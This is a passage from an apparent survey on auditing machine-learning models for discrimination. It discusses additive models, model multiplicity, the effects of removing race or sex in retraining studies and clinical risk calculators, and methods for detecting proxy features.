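Chang and colleagues tested how well GAMs recover patterns in data by creating datasets with known answers. They trained five kinds of GAM on each of six real datasets, used the trained models to generate new outcomes, and checked how closely each algorithm recovered the shape functions behind those outcomes. Algorithms did best on outcomes from their own kind of model, so Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result on each dataset, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. The average scores were 54 for FLAM, 52 for a GAM made with the boosting package XGBoost, 38 for the standard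 EBM, 35 for splines and 23 for the greedy EBM. The greedy EBM is therefore the least reliable guide to the data of these five, and the standard EBM is clearly not the best.

When features are correlated, the data may not determine the shape functions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain that if a combination of other features can closely approximate a function of one feature, a model can use either the function or the combination without changing its predictions much. In their example, the outcome depends on a feature $X_5$, which is the square of $X_3$ plus a little noise. A GAM that used $X_5$ had a test error of 0.528, and one that used $X_3$ instead had an error of 0.539. The difference was about as large as the variation between training runs, although $X_5$ affects the outcome directly and $X_3$ does so only through other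 features.

### How much accurate models can differ

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. An auditor can report the range of reliance on race across this set instead of one model's reliance. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) did this for models fitted to the COMPAS data. Shuffling race and sex together raised the reference model's loss by 9%, but across all the well-performing models the increase could be from 0% to 56%.

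Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, studied how a model's reliance on one feature depends on its reliance on another. They predicted reoffending for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found accurate logistic models and decision trees that did not rely on race. Models tended to rely on race only when they did not rely on prior criminal history. They recommend choosing one of the accurate models that does not explicitly rely on race or gender, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Such a model does not use race directly, but if criminal history can stand in for race in it, the model may still carry part of race's effect.

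The direction of an effect can also differ between good models. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 10,000 nearly optimal GAMs that predict deaths in intensive care. In 7,012 of them, the shape function for one blood oxygen measure dropped suddenly at the same point, but in some of the others it jumped there. Only about 0.01% of the patients fell in that part of the range, so even a very large change there hardly affected the overall loss. The bar for the 11 Native American defendants could easily change direction between models for the same reason.

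Explanations can differ even when models make the same decision. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared SHAP rankings only for people for whom all five models made the same prediction. Rank correlations averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In a sample of 200 people from the Adult data, the top three features were years of education, sex and age for the logistic regression, and marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost. An auditor who looked only at the top three would flag sex in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost.

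These models were only roughly equal: the logistic regression averaged 79% accuracy and the tree-based models about 82%. They agreed on the predicted class, but their probabilities could differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also cautions that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently. This applies less to GAMs, whose plots are the models' actual formulas.

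Some disagreement is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair. If one good model relies more on A than on B and another relies more on B, a ranking that follows each model must change when retraining replaces one with the other. A ranking that stays the same must contradict one of the models or rank the two features as tied.

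They add that a SHAP audit for proxy discrimination can be no better than a coin flip. That is true of interchangeable features, but most proxies are not interchangeable. In the salary data, part-time work matches group membership for 90% of employees, yet with enough records an aware model can still distinguish the two features. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 independently trained models reduced reversals in the ranking to below 1%, but this method reports interchangeable features as tied.

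Averaging copies trained with one algorithm doesn't remove that algorithm's tendencies, and a narrow error bar doesn't rule them out. Even the confidence intervals of Fang and colleagues cover only one training procedure. An auditor who wants to make a claim about the data, and not just about one model, should train GAMs with several algorithms and report how much the effect of race varies among the GAMs that predict equally well.

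## Experiments on public data: deleting the column or deleting its contribution

Mathematically, deleting the protected attribute and retraining can shrink the group gap a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the data. Results from experiments on real records look contradictory. Deleting gender from the Adult income data changed almost nothing, while deleting sex from newer US census data removed up to four fifths of the gap between men and women.

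### The two retraining studies

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, used the Adult data, from a 1994 US census, as a stand-in for a bank's loan decisions. They trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient-boosted trees to predict who earns more than $50,000, with and without the gender column. They then divided the share of women predicted to earn that much by the share of men. This ratio was 0.36 in the recorded incomes and even lower in the models' predictions. Deleting gender barely changed the ratio or the accuracy.

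Besse and colleagues attribute this to the models reconstructing gender from correlated features, or proxies. They had already removed the dataset's most obvious proxy, the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", but marital status was still in the data.

Another of their tests suggests a slightly different explanation. They kept gender in the models and gave each person the better of two decisions, one based on the recorded gender and one on the opposite. If the aware models had been rejecting many women whom they would have accepted as men, this should have raised the ratio noticeably, but it had little effect. Gender therefore seems to have decided few cases even before the column was deleted, with other features already accounting for most of the disparity. That is a good reason not to rely on deletion, but it doesn't show that proxies replaced the missing column.

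Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without the protected attribute on three larger or newer datasets: US census records on the incomes of about 1.7 million people, US census records on the employment of 3.2 million, and Swiss records on 69,372 job seekers. They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees, and measured the difference in acceptance rates between groups at a cutoff of 50%. Removing the attribute reduced this difference by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% and sometimes rose. For race in the US data, the reduction was around 20%. The largest reductions, about 80%, were for sex, with logistic regression on the income data and boosted trees on the employment data.

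### Why the results differ

Besse and colleagues define disparate impact as a ratio of acceptance rates, while Höltgen and Oliver define it as a difference. Suppose an aware model accepts 25% of men and 7% of women, and the retrained model accepts 20% and 5.6%. The ratio is 0.28 both times, so Besse and colleagues would report no change. The difference falls from 18 points to 14.4, so Höltgen and Oliver would report a 20% reduction. The choice of measure could therefore explain the smaller reductions, but not the largest ones, because if the ratio stays the same, the difference falls by 80% only when both acceptance rates also fall by 80%.

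A large relative reduction can also be small in absolute terms. In the employment data, the recorded employment rates of men and women differ by only 6 percentage points. If a model's acceptance rates for men and women differ by about as much, an 80% reduction narrows the gap by less than 5 points.

The number of people near the cutoff probably matters more. In the income data, Höltgen and Oliver's logistic regression lowers every woman's log-odds of a high income by 0.86. A woman whom the model scores between 30% and 50% would therefore pass the cutoff if it scored her as a man. Suppose a developer sets this weight to zero and leaves everything else in the model alone. With $c$ for the weight, $r$ for the aware model's score and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the gap after deletion is

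$$\text{gap}_{\text{after}} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \Pr\big(\sigma(c) \le r < 0.5 \mid s = 1\big)$$

as long as women still have the lower acceptance rate. The probability on the right is the share of women whose decision changes. A large weight can change few decisions if hardly any women score in that range.

The Adult data may be such a case. The EBM trained on Adult in InterpretML's documentation has a gender gap of about 0.71 in log-odds, not much smaller than 0.86. But only 24% of the people in Besse and colleagues' data, and only about 11% of the women, earn more than $50,000, so most women are probably well below the cutoff whatever the model does with gender. Incomes above $50,000 were more common by the time the newer data were collected. In a small model for New York that uses only education, Höltgen and Oliver's cutoff accepts 39% of men and 45% of women.

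Close calls also explain why accuracy barely changes. If a woman has a 45% chance of a high income, rejecting her is correct 55% of the time and accepting her is correct 45% of the time. If a tenth of the people in the data had that same 45% chance, switching their decisions from reject to accept would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. The gap between groups could change far more, because every switch goes in the same direction. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models treat people alike.

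The New York example also shows the effect of the model class. With education and sex as inputs, the logistic regression accepts women with at least a master's degree and men with at least an associate's degree. It accepts 48% of men and 21% of women, a gap of 26.5 points. Boosted trees with the same two inputs accept 39% and 21%, a gap of 17.7 points. Logistic regression has to add the same amount to the log-odds of every man, whatever his education. This shift changes probabilities most near the 50% cutoff.

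Once sex is removed, both kinds of model use the same education cutoff for everyone. The gap reverses to 6 points in women's favor because more women in the sample have advanced degrees. Accuracy is 69.9%, against 70.0% for the aware logistic regression. Höltgen and Oliver count this as a large reduction in disparate impact. The gap is much smaller in absolute size, but an auditor should also report that its sign changed.

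An aware model can produce a bigger gap in decisions than the gap in the data. Suppose everyone in one group has a 55% chance of the outcome and everyone in the other has a 45% chance. A perfectly calibrated model with a 50% cutoff would accept everyone in the first group and no one in the second, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. In Höltgen and Oliver's income data, the aware logistic regression's gap was well above the recorded 15-point difference. Deleting sex removed a disparity that the model and the cutoff had added.

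Proxy strength should matter too, since deleting the column would remove no information if the other features predicted sex perfectly. Neither study measured how well they do. Höltgen and Oliver's income data include marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which sound like good proxies, yet the gap still fell by about 80% in the logistic regression. Weaker proxies may be part of the explanation, but nobody has tested this on these data.

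Some of the differences between studies could also be due to chance. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that disparate impact varied substantially when researchers retrained the same kind of model on the same task. One model trained with the protected attribute and one trained without it can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the deleted column. Besse and colleagues used ten splits of the data, and Höltgen and Oliver used several random splits, training both models in each pair on the same one, so neither result depends on a single pair of models.

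### Austria's job-seeker model

Austria's employment service planned to sort job seekers by their predicted chance of finding work and to offer expensive training only to the middle group, not to those with the lowest chances, called group C. The published version of the model is a logistic regression that subtracts 0.14 from women's log-odds and a further amount for care duties, which it counts only for women. The model placed 5% of women and 3% of men in group C. Defenders of the system answered that the predictions reflected people's real chances on the labor market. After several delays, the service had still not deployed the system when Höltgen and Oliver wrote about it.

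Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian records, so they approximated the system with their Swiss data. Their models predict a job seeker's chance of being employed for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and anyone below 25% goes into group C. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with differences in percentage points computed before rounding.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Difference | AUC |
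|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

Deletion removed roughly two thirds of the difference in both kinds of model. The absolute effect was much larger with boosted trees, where about one woman in 45 left group C and one man in 170 entered it. The logistic regressions differed by half a point, about as much as the results varied between splits.

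The two versions rank job seekers almost equally well by AUC, which is a fair reply to the claim that a model must include gender to reflect people's real chances. However, the AUC summarizes the whole ranking, while eligibility depends only on who falls below 25%. Checking which version was right about the women who left group C would require knowing how many of them found work. Whether leaving group C was good for them depends on whether training helps people with low chances, and Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge that the data on past employment can't show this.

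They advise building both versions where possible and justifying the use of a protected attribute if it stays in, rather than excluding protected attributes by default.

### Deleting the contribution after training

Train-then-mask removes the contribution from a finished model instead of retraining without the column. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, tried a similar deletion on a neural network, using data from a Chinese blood bank. The bank had sent text messages to randomly chosen people from a list of 60,000 potential donors, offering a small gift for giving blood. The researchers wanted a model that decides whom to message. They proceeded in five steps:

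1. Train neural networks to predict whether a person donates, one for people who got a message and one for people who didn't.
2. Search the networks for pairs of features with a strong joint effect.
3. Train a GAM to copy the networks' predictions. Single features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the predictions, and adding the selected pairs raised this to 98.5%.
4. Subtract the GAM's term for the protected attribute from the networks' predictions, in full or in part.
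5. Decide whom to message with the altered predictions, and estimate the results from people whose random assignment happened to match the decision.

The experiments used two parity ratios, both capped at 100%. Treatment parity compares the share of each group that would get a message. Outcome parity compares the average donation from people in each group who get a message.

Subtracting the joint term for gender and weight raised treatment parity between men and women from 92.4% to 98.6%. Outcome parity rose slightly, from 57.4% to 59.7%, and the estimated economic value stayed at 2.98 yuan per person. Even choosing recipients at random gave a treatment parity of only 97.5%, so 98.6% is about as equal as this test can detect.

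The starting parity of 92.4% is less certain than the table of results suggests. In another experiment by Enouen and colleagues on the same data, the neural network's treatment parity for gender was 87.0%, a difference nearly as large as the improvement from deletion. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because parity rose steadily as they removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the term.

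The effect of age was harder to remove. With the age terms intact, treatment parity between people under 30 and everyone else was 85.0%. It peaked at 98.4% when Enouen and colleagues removed 80% of the terms, then fell to 94.6% when they removed all of them, which they suspect was an overcorrection. Masking had a similar effect in the salary example where group membership raised pay.

A developer could stop at 80%, but that figure comes from looking at the parity results, so it would need confirmation on new data. It also has no meaning of its own, whereas full deletion at least ensures that the model's score does not depend on the value entered for the attribute, which a firm can state and an auditor can check. Full deletion requires removing every term that contains the attribute. Deleting a pair term alone has a definite meaning only after purification.

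Enouen and colleagues also built a dataset with four protected attributes and eight ordinary features, in which only the ordinary features affect the outcome. When they increased the correlation between one attribute and those features, the models treated the two groups less equally. Deleting that attribute's terms from the GAM improved treatment parity but lowered outcome parity to below 80%.

Such a conflict arises easily. Suppose members of one group are less likely to respond to a message. A model with this information will select only the group members most likely to respond. If the developer removes the information, more of the group get messages, including people less likely to respond, and the average response among the group's recipients falls. Because a message is both an offer of a gift and a request for a blood donation, neither parity ratio is obviously the right one here.

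An odd result weakens this synthetic experiment. Even with no correlation, deleting the attribute's terms raised the model's average squared error from 0.007 to 0.054. Deleting the terms of an irrelevant, uncorrelated attribute should not increase the error. Those terms apparently included part of another feature's effect, so the damage to outcome parity may also come partly from the GAM's failure to separate the features' effects.

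### Clinical models with and without race

Medicine has the largest collection of paired models, because doctors have argued for years about whether risk calculators should include race. The outcomes in these studies are often diseases, which makes it easier to say how much an accurate prediction helps the patient.

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps decide how often women should have mammograms. Their data covered 931,186 women. For those screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61% of the advanced cancers that occurred among Black women, and 28% too many among Asian women. With race, predictions matched the observed number in each group. This match is less informative than the 61% figure, because a model with a separate term for each group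 usually reproduces the group averages in the data used to fit it.

The model flags women at intermediate or high risk for more screening. It flagged 75.3% of the Black women who went on to develop advanced cancer when race was included, but only 47.5% when it was not. Removing race lowered the AUC only from 0.682 to 0.677, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have seen almost no reason to keep it. But including race also raised the share of all Black women flagged from 24.1% to 58.5%, and most of those flagged will never develop advanced cancer.

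Including race in a model can also correct for less reliable records for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 Black and white adults. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants and not at all among Black participants. Black participants also reported one less often, although they had more cancer, which suggests that their family histories were incomplete. A model without race gave everybody the same intermediate weight for family history. Adding race and an interaction between race and family history raised the Black share of the half predicted to be at higher risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Zink and colleagues caution that this may not work if the model learns from a biased target.

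The prediction target, hospital admission, is the main problem in a study that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with and without race on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. To isolate the effect of race, they gave both versions the same training batches and the same starting weights, apart from the extra weights for race, and repeated the training 50 times. Both versions were 76.8% accurate, but adding race lowered the share of admitted Black patients whose admission the model predicted from 53.5% to 43.2%. For admitted Hispanic patients, the share fell from 48.9% to 38.9%.

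Among the 7,113 visits in the test data that ended with a Black patient's admission, the model with race missed about 730 more than the model without race. It also raised about 770 fewer false alarms for Black patients, which is why accuracy hardly changed. In a SHAP audit of the same model, race had a modest global score, far below those of the patient's main complaint and age, even though it had a large effect on decisions near the cutoff.

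The breast cancer and emergency department results have the same cause, which is that adding race moves each group's predictions toward that group's recorded average. Black women had more recorded cases of advanced breast cancer, so including race raised their predicted risk. Black patients had fewer recorded admissions (28.6% of visits, against 43.4% for white patients), so including race lowered their predicted chance of admission. A cancer diagnosis is fairly good evidence that the patient had cancer, but an admission is a decision by hospital staff, and possibly by the patient, so a low rate may reflect less need or worse treatment. Licoppe and colleagues' data can't distinguish these, but their recommendation to leave race out unless someone has first evaluated its impact seems reasonable for a target like admission.

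Even when the target is a disease, whether including race makes a model fairer can depend on the fairness metric. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race for 4,230 patients in California who had undergone surgery. Including race improved calibration for Black patients and reduced the share of recurrences that the model missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%. But it widened the largest difference in false-positive rates between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. A summary measure that weighs correct warnings against false ones improved for Hispanic and Asian patients and got worse for Black and white patients. The drop from 12.0% to 9.2% amounts to only three or four people, since roughly 120 Hispanic patients had a recurrence within three years.

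Some clinical calculators have stopped using race without becoming less accurate. The review *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes one that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean. The calculator's 2007 version estimated a 15–18% lower chance for Black and Hispanic women than for white women. The 2021 version uses clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure instead of race and performs equally well. The review also cites lung function equations that predict respiratory disease and death about as accurately without race.

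Replacing race with a social measure has worked less well for heart disease. The American Heart Association's PREVENT calculator, introduced in 2023, dropped race and offers an index of deprivation by zip code. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that switching to PREVENT lowered estimated risk by the largest percentage for Black patients, even with the index included. That could reduce their access to cholesterol-lowering statins. But the switch does not isolate the effect of deleting race. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* notes that PREVENT also uses newer patient data and accounts for kidney function and body mass index.

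Some estimates of race's contribution involve no retraining. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* defends keeping race by calculating from the race coefficient that removal would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. This is the effect of deleting the contribution; deleting the column and retraining would probably lower the predicted risk by less, so the two kinds of removal need separate estimates.

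### Limits of retraining experiments

Retraining experiments compare predictions on stored records, not the decisions an employer or hospital makes. Besse and colleagues' results are about a common benchmark task, predicting whether a person in the 1994 census earned $50,000, which no bank uses to grant loans. Results can also depend on the chosen cutoff. Höltgen and Oliver used 50% for their main comparisons, but a lender with a cutoff of 80% would have different people near it, so deleting the same column could change the gap by a very different amount.

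The comparison also accepts the inputs as recorded. *Automating Racism*, a study of how pregnant patients encountered the birth calculator, points out that the version without race treats every earlier cesarean as medically necessary. Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary first cesareans, so past treatment can still affect who needs the calculator, and retraining on the same records would not reveal this.

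What happens after the prediction matters just as much. US cholesterol guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2026, and *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* found that people newly eligible for statins were not concentrated in any racial group after accounting for clinical factors. According to the paper, fairness will depend on whether those people get treatment and stay on it. Staff may also override a model more often for some patients than for others, and records that predate the model contain no information about this.

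Enouen and colleagues' blood-donation study comes closest to evidence about real use, because the bank chose recipients at random, which let the researchers estimate donations under each policy. Courts and hospitals can't assign treatment at random for an audit. For such cases, Enouen and colleagues suggest switching at random between two decision algorithms that have both passed review. Aware and unaware versions of the same model would be natural candidates, and the comparison would measure what happened to people under each.

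## Finding proxies among the remaining features

How well the remaining features predict sex or race might help explain why the two retraining studies' results differed, but neither study measured it. An auditor can measure it as Ceccon and colleagues do, by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs. They score this model by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if the other inputs fully reveal group membership.

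In the salary example, experience alone predicts group membership with an AUC of about 0.76. Adding past part-time work, which matches group membership for 90% of employees, raises the AUC to about 0.95.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) recommends running this test with the same kind of model as the one under audit. A linear test could miss a combination of features that a deployed tree model can use.

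A high AUC shows that proxies exist, but not that the audited model uses them, because the test involves only the data. Suppose the firm trains two models on experience $x$ and past part-time work $z$. The unaware model, $2.25x - 2.20z$, deducts 2,200 dollars for part-time work, while the train-then-mask model, $2x$, gives it no weight. The test gives an AUC of 0.95 for both.

Weerts and colleagues call these two things proxy capacity and proxy use, a distinction they take from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* A model may leave a proxy unused because it doesn't help predict the target, or because other features predict the target better. Capacity alone would also be an unworkable standard for banning models, because the ban would cover most machine-learned models. Given enough features, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from the inputs, as Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017)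 point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*.

### What counts as using a proxy

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program made up of smaller calculations. The model uses a proxy if at least one of those calculations meets two conditions:

- Its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute.
- Changing its result can change the model's output.

Their examples involve a bank that decides on home loans by zip code. Suppose the bank serves four zip codes with equal numbers of applicants. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. In each zip code, half of the applicants have shown high interest in a loan and half low interest.

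A "suburb rule" approves everyone in W1 and B1 and nobody else. A "masked rule" approves the high-interest applicants in W1 and W2 and the low-interest applicants in B1 and B2, who are less likely to take the loan. Both rules approve exactly half of each racial group, so both satisfy demographic parity.

The masked rule uses a proxy because it contains the calculation "is the zip code B1 or B2?", whose answer is equivalent to the applicant's race, and reversing that answer reverses the decision. The suburb rule contains the calculation "is the zip code W1 or B1?", which determines every decision but is unrelated to race. The suburb rule therefore does not use a proxy, even though the bank could have worked out every applicant's race from the zip code.

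Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also define a degree of association between a calculation's result $X$ and the attribute $Z$:

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association score is 1 if each variable fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the calculation's result is replaced with the result for a randomly drawn applicant. The calculations in the masked rule and the suburb rule both have an influence of 0.5, but the association is 1 for the masked rule and 0 for the suburb rule.

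An auditor then has to choose a minimum association, which is difficult. In the salary example, past part-time work has an association of only 0.36 with group membership. In the harmless suburb rule, the complete zip code has an association of 0.5, because race can be inferred from the zip code but not the other way around. Any threshold low enough to catch part-time work would also catch the zip code.

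The method also requires the model's formula. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements. One of these is that a model doesn't use a proxy if its inputs are unrelated to the attribute. Their definition therefore depends on how a developer writes the model, and two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues assume the developer cooperates and isn't trying to hide anything.

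Datta and colleagues have a human judge, not the definition, decide whether a use is acceptable. They call a use proxy discrimination only if the judge rejects it.

### Searching for the most revealing values

An AUC averages over everyone, so it can miss a value that reveals the group membership of only a few people. Sharma (2026) proposes a test for such values in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending company that funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them.

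The test examines one feature and one group at a time:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions. A category such as "Wife" is a region of its own, and a numeric feature can be cut into ten equally large parts.
2. Calculate the share of group members in each region.
3. Take the highest share and compare it with a threshold $T$. If the share is at least $T$, the feature is a proxy.

The threshold depends on the group's share of the whole dataset, $\pi$, and on a number $B$ that the auditor chooses. $B$ is the factor by which a region must raise the odds of membership:

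$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

With $B = 19$ and $\pi = 0.2$, the odds of membership start at 0.25 and must rise to 4.75, which corresponds to a share of 0.826. A fixed threshold of 95% would require the odds to rise by a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the data, but by a factor of about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so an audit that used it would almost never find proxies for small groups.

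Sharma compared the test with other measures on 10,000 simulated records, a fifth of them group members, using three kinds of proxy. In the "ramp", the share of members rises steadily with the feature. In the "pocket", members are concentrated in one tenth of the records near the middle of the range. The "rare value" occurs in 1% of records. The table gives average results when each proxy was built to reach the threshold of 0.826.

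| Proxy | Highest group share | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.204 |
| Pocket | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.098 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.009 |

Correlation missed the pocket because members there have about the same average value as everyone else. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, fell by more than half for the pocket and almost to zero for the rare value. Sharma's statistic was similar for all three, but slightly below 0.826 each time, so a proxy exactly at the threshold would often go undetected. Proxies built with a factor of 40 exceeded the threshold on average.

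The comparison is unfair to AUC in one respect, because for numeric features Sharma ranked people by the feature's raw value instead of training a model to predict membership from it. A decision tree could learn that membership is concentrated in the middle, and the simulation's settings imply that it would reach an AUC of about 0.70 on the pocket. AUC is still weak at detecting the rare value, where even the best possible model would reach only about 0.52.

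Smaller regions let the test detect smaller pockets, but they also cause more false alarms, because the test uses the largest of many noisy estimates. If every region held a single record, the highest share would always be 100%. Sharma recommends comparing a lower confidence bound with $T$ instead of the estimate.

### Husbands and wives in the Adult data

In the Adult income data, for example, Weerts and colleagues count 19,716 people whose relationship entry is "Husband", all but one of them male, and 2,331 whose entry is "Wife", all but three of them female. Yet the mutual information between relationship and sex is only 0.271, on what they describe as a 0-to-1 scale, because entries such as "Own-child" are common among both sexes. With $B = 19$, Sharma's test identified "Husband" as a proxy for being male and "Wife" as a proxy for being female.

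Marital status passed. Men make up 89% of people married to a civilian spouse, which is below the 97.5% threshold for men, who make up 67% of the data. Besse and colleagues kept this column when they removed relationship. It is not very revealing by itself, but it may still help reveal a person's sex when combined with other columns.

For race, the test flagged several countries of birth, including the Philippines and China for the Asian and Pacific Islander group. Mutual information gave a higher score to "United States", although only 1% of people with that birthplace belong to the group. The score is higher because being born in the United States is informative about many people, even though it doesn't identify any of them as members.

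The test can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the group. It flagged "Dominican Republic" for the racial category "Other", although only 20% of the 103 people born there are in that category. The category makes up 0.8% of the data, so its threshold is about 14%.

Flagging a feature as a proxy does not settle the legal question either. Weerts and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's highest court refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

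### Removing, adjusting or keeping a proxy

The usual response to a proxy is to remove it, but this also discards whatever else the column predicts. In the salary example, the firm loses nothing it should want by removing past part-time work, because part-time work never affected pay. Removing experience, however, would discard a real qualification.

Sharma studied how removing a proxy affects the performance of a model that uses 2018 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test identified education as a proxy for the racial category "some other race alone", which makes up 11.7% of the data. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower bound on the group's share was 29%, just above the test's threshold of 28%. Removing education reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

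This result depends on $B = 3$. With $B = 19$, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have passed easily. The choice of $B$ alone can determine whether a firm must drop one of its best predictors.

Sharma adjusts the proxy instead of removing it. A small neural network calculates a correction from each person's other features and adds it to their education level. The network is trained to lower the highest group share, with a penalty on large corrections. A lower penalty gives a stronger adjustment. The developer needs group membership to train the adjuster but not to use it. The table compares the neural-network adjuster with removing education and with adding random noise to it. "AUC gain kept" is the share of education's contribution to the AUC that remained.

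| Version of education | Highest group share | Implied B | AUC gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 3.16 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.256 | 2.61 | 11% |
| Adjusted, weakest setting | 0.291 | 3.11 | 98% |
| Adjusted, stronger | 0.240 | 2.40 | 89% |
| Adjusted, stronger still | 0.161 | 1.45 | 77% |
| Adjusted, strongest | 0.140 | 1.23 | 51% |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0.97 | 0% |

At the three stronger settings, the adjuster kept 51% to 89% of the gain and brought education below the threshold. The weakest setting kept almost all of the gain but left education above the threshold. Random noise was clearly worse, since it destroyed most of the useful information and barely reduced the group share.

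A more serious problem with the adjuster is that the income model receives both the adjusted education level and the other features that determined the correction. A flexible model can learn the correction from those features and subtract it. Although the adjusted column passes a test of single columns, it and the other features together contain exactly as much information about race as the original columns did.

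Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, had already dealt with this by adjusting each feature in turn, taking account of race and the features already adjusted, until the whole set was jointly independent of race. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, models trained without race still predicted very different rearrest risks for different racial groups. After the adjustment, the predictions were nearly the same for each group, with only a slight loss of accuracy. But the firm must know each person's race whenever it uses the model, because the adjustment depends on it. The adjustment also removes differences between groups that may have nothing to do with discrimination.

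A firm can also keep a proxy and justify it. Credit scores differ between racial groups, yet the lending industry doesn't regard them as a disparate-treatment risk. Sharma suggests using the implied $B$ of such accepted features as a reference point when choosing the threshold. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but it would also build in any mistakes in that practice.

A Federal Reserve definition that Sharma cites is a better criterion for a justification. It counts a feature as a proxy only if the feature predicts the outcome entirely through its association with the group. An auditor can check this with the aware model. In the salary data, part-time work is a proxy because it has no weight once the model includes group membership, while experience isn't, because it is still worth 2,000 dollars a year. Sharma objects that the answer changes with the prediction target,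 but a justification ought to depend on what the firm is predicting. The definition is weaker on mixed cases. It doesn't treat experience as a proxy at all, even though about 250 dollars of its weight in the unaware model with both features comes from the penalty.

Weerts and colleagues explain that using a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment. A firm generally cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that the feature is useful. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could be disadvantaged by the rule, so it discriminated directly even though it didn't mention sex.

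Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link, not just a strong correlation. They think "Husband" and "Wife" almost certainly have such a link to sex. Features with a weaker link usually fall under indirect discrimination, which a firm can justify.

### Why testing one feature at a time misses combinations

Sharma's test would not flag either feature in the salary example as a proxy. The protected group makes up half of the employees, so with $B = 19$ the threshold is 95%. Members make up about 87% of the least experienced tenth of employees and 90% of former part-timers, both below the threshold. But they make up about 98% of the employees who belong to both groups.

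Weerts and colleagues call a single feature that reveals the protected attribute a simple proxy, and a set of features that together reveal it a complex proxy. For example, suppose a boys' school started admitting girls. Neither attendance at the school nor age reveals a person's sex on its own, but a former pupil above a certain age must be a man, because the school admitted only boys at the time.

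In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) describe a similar case in a widely used German credit dataset. The dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car, so every single applicant for a car loan was a man. They show how a model could approve such an applicant for reasons that don't include sex but apply only to men. However, a pattern in one dataset may be a coincidence, and even one unmarried woman applying for a car loan would disprove it.

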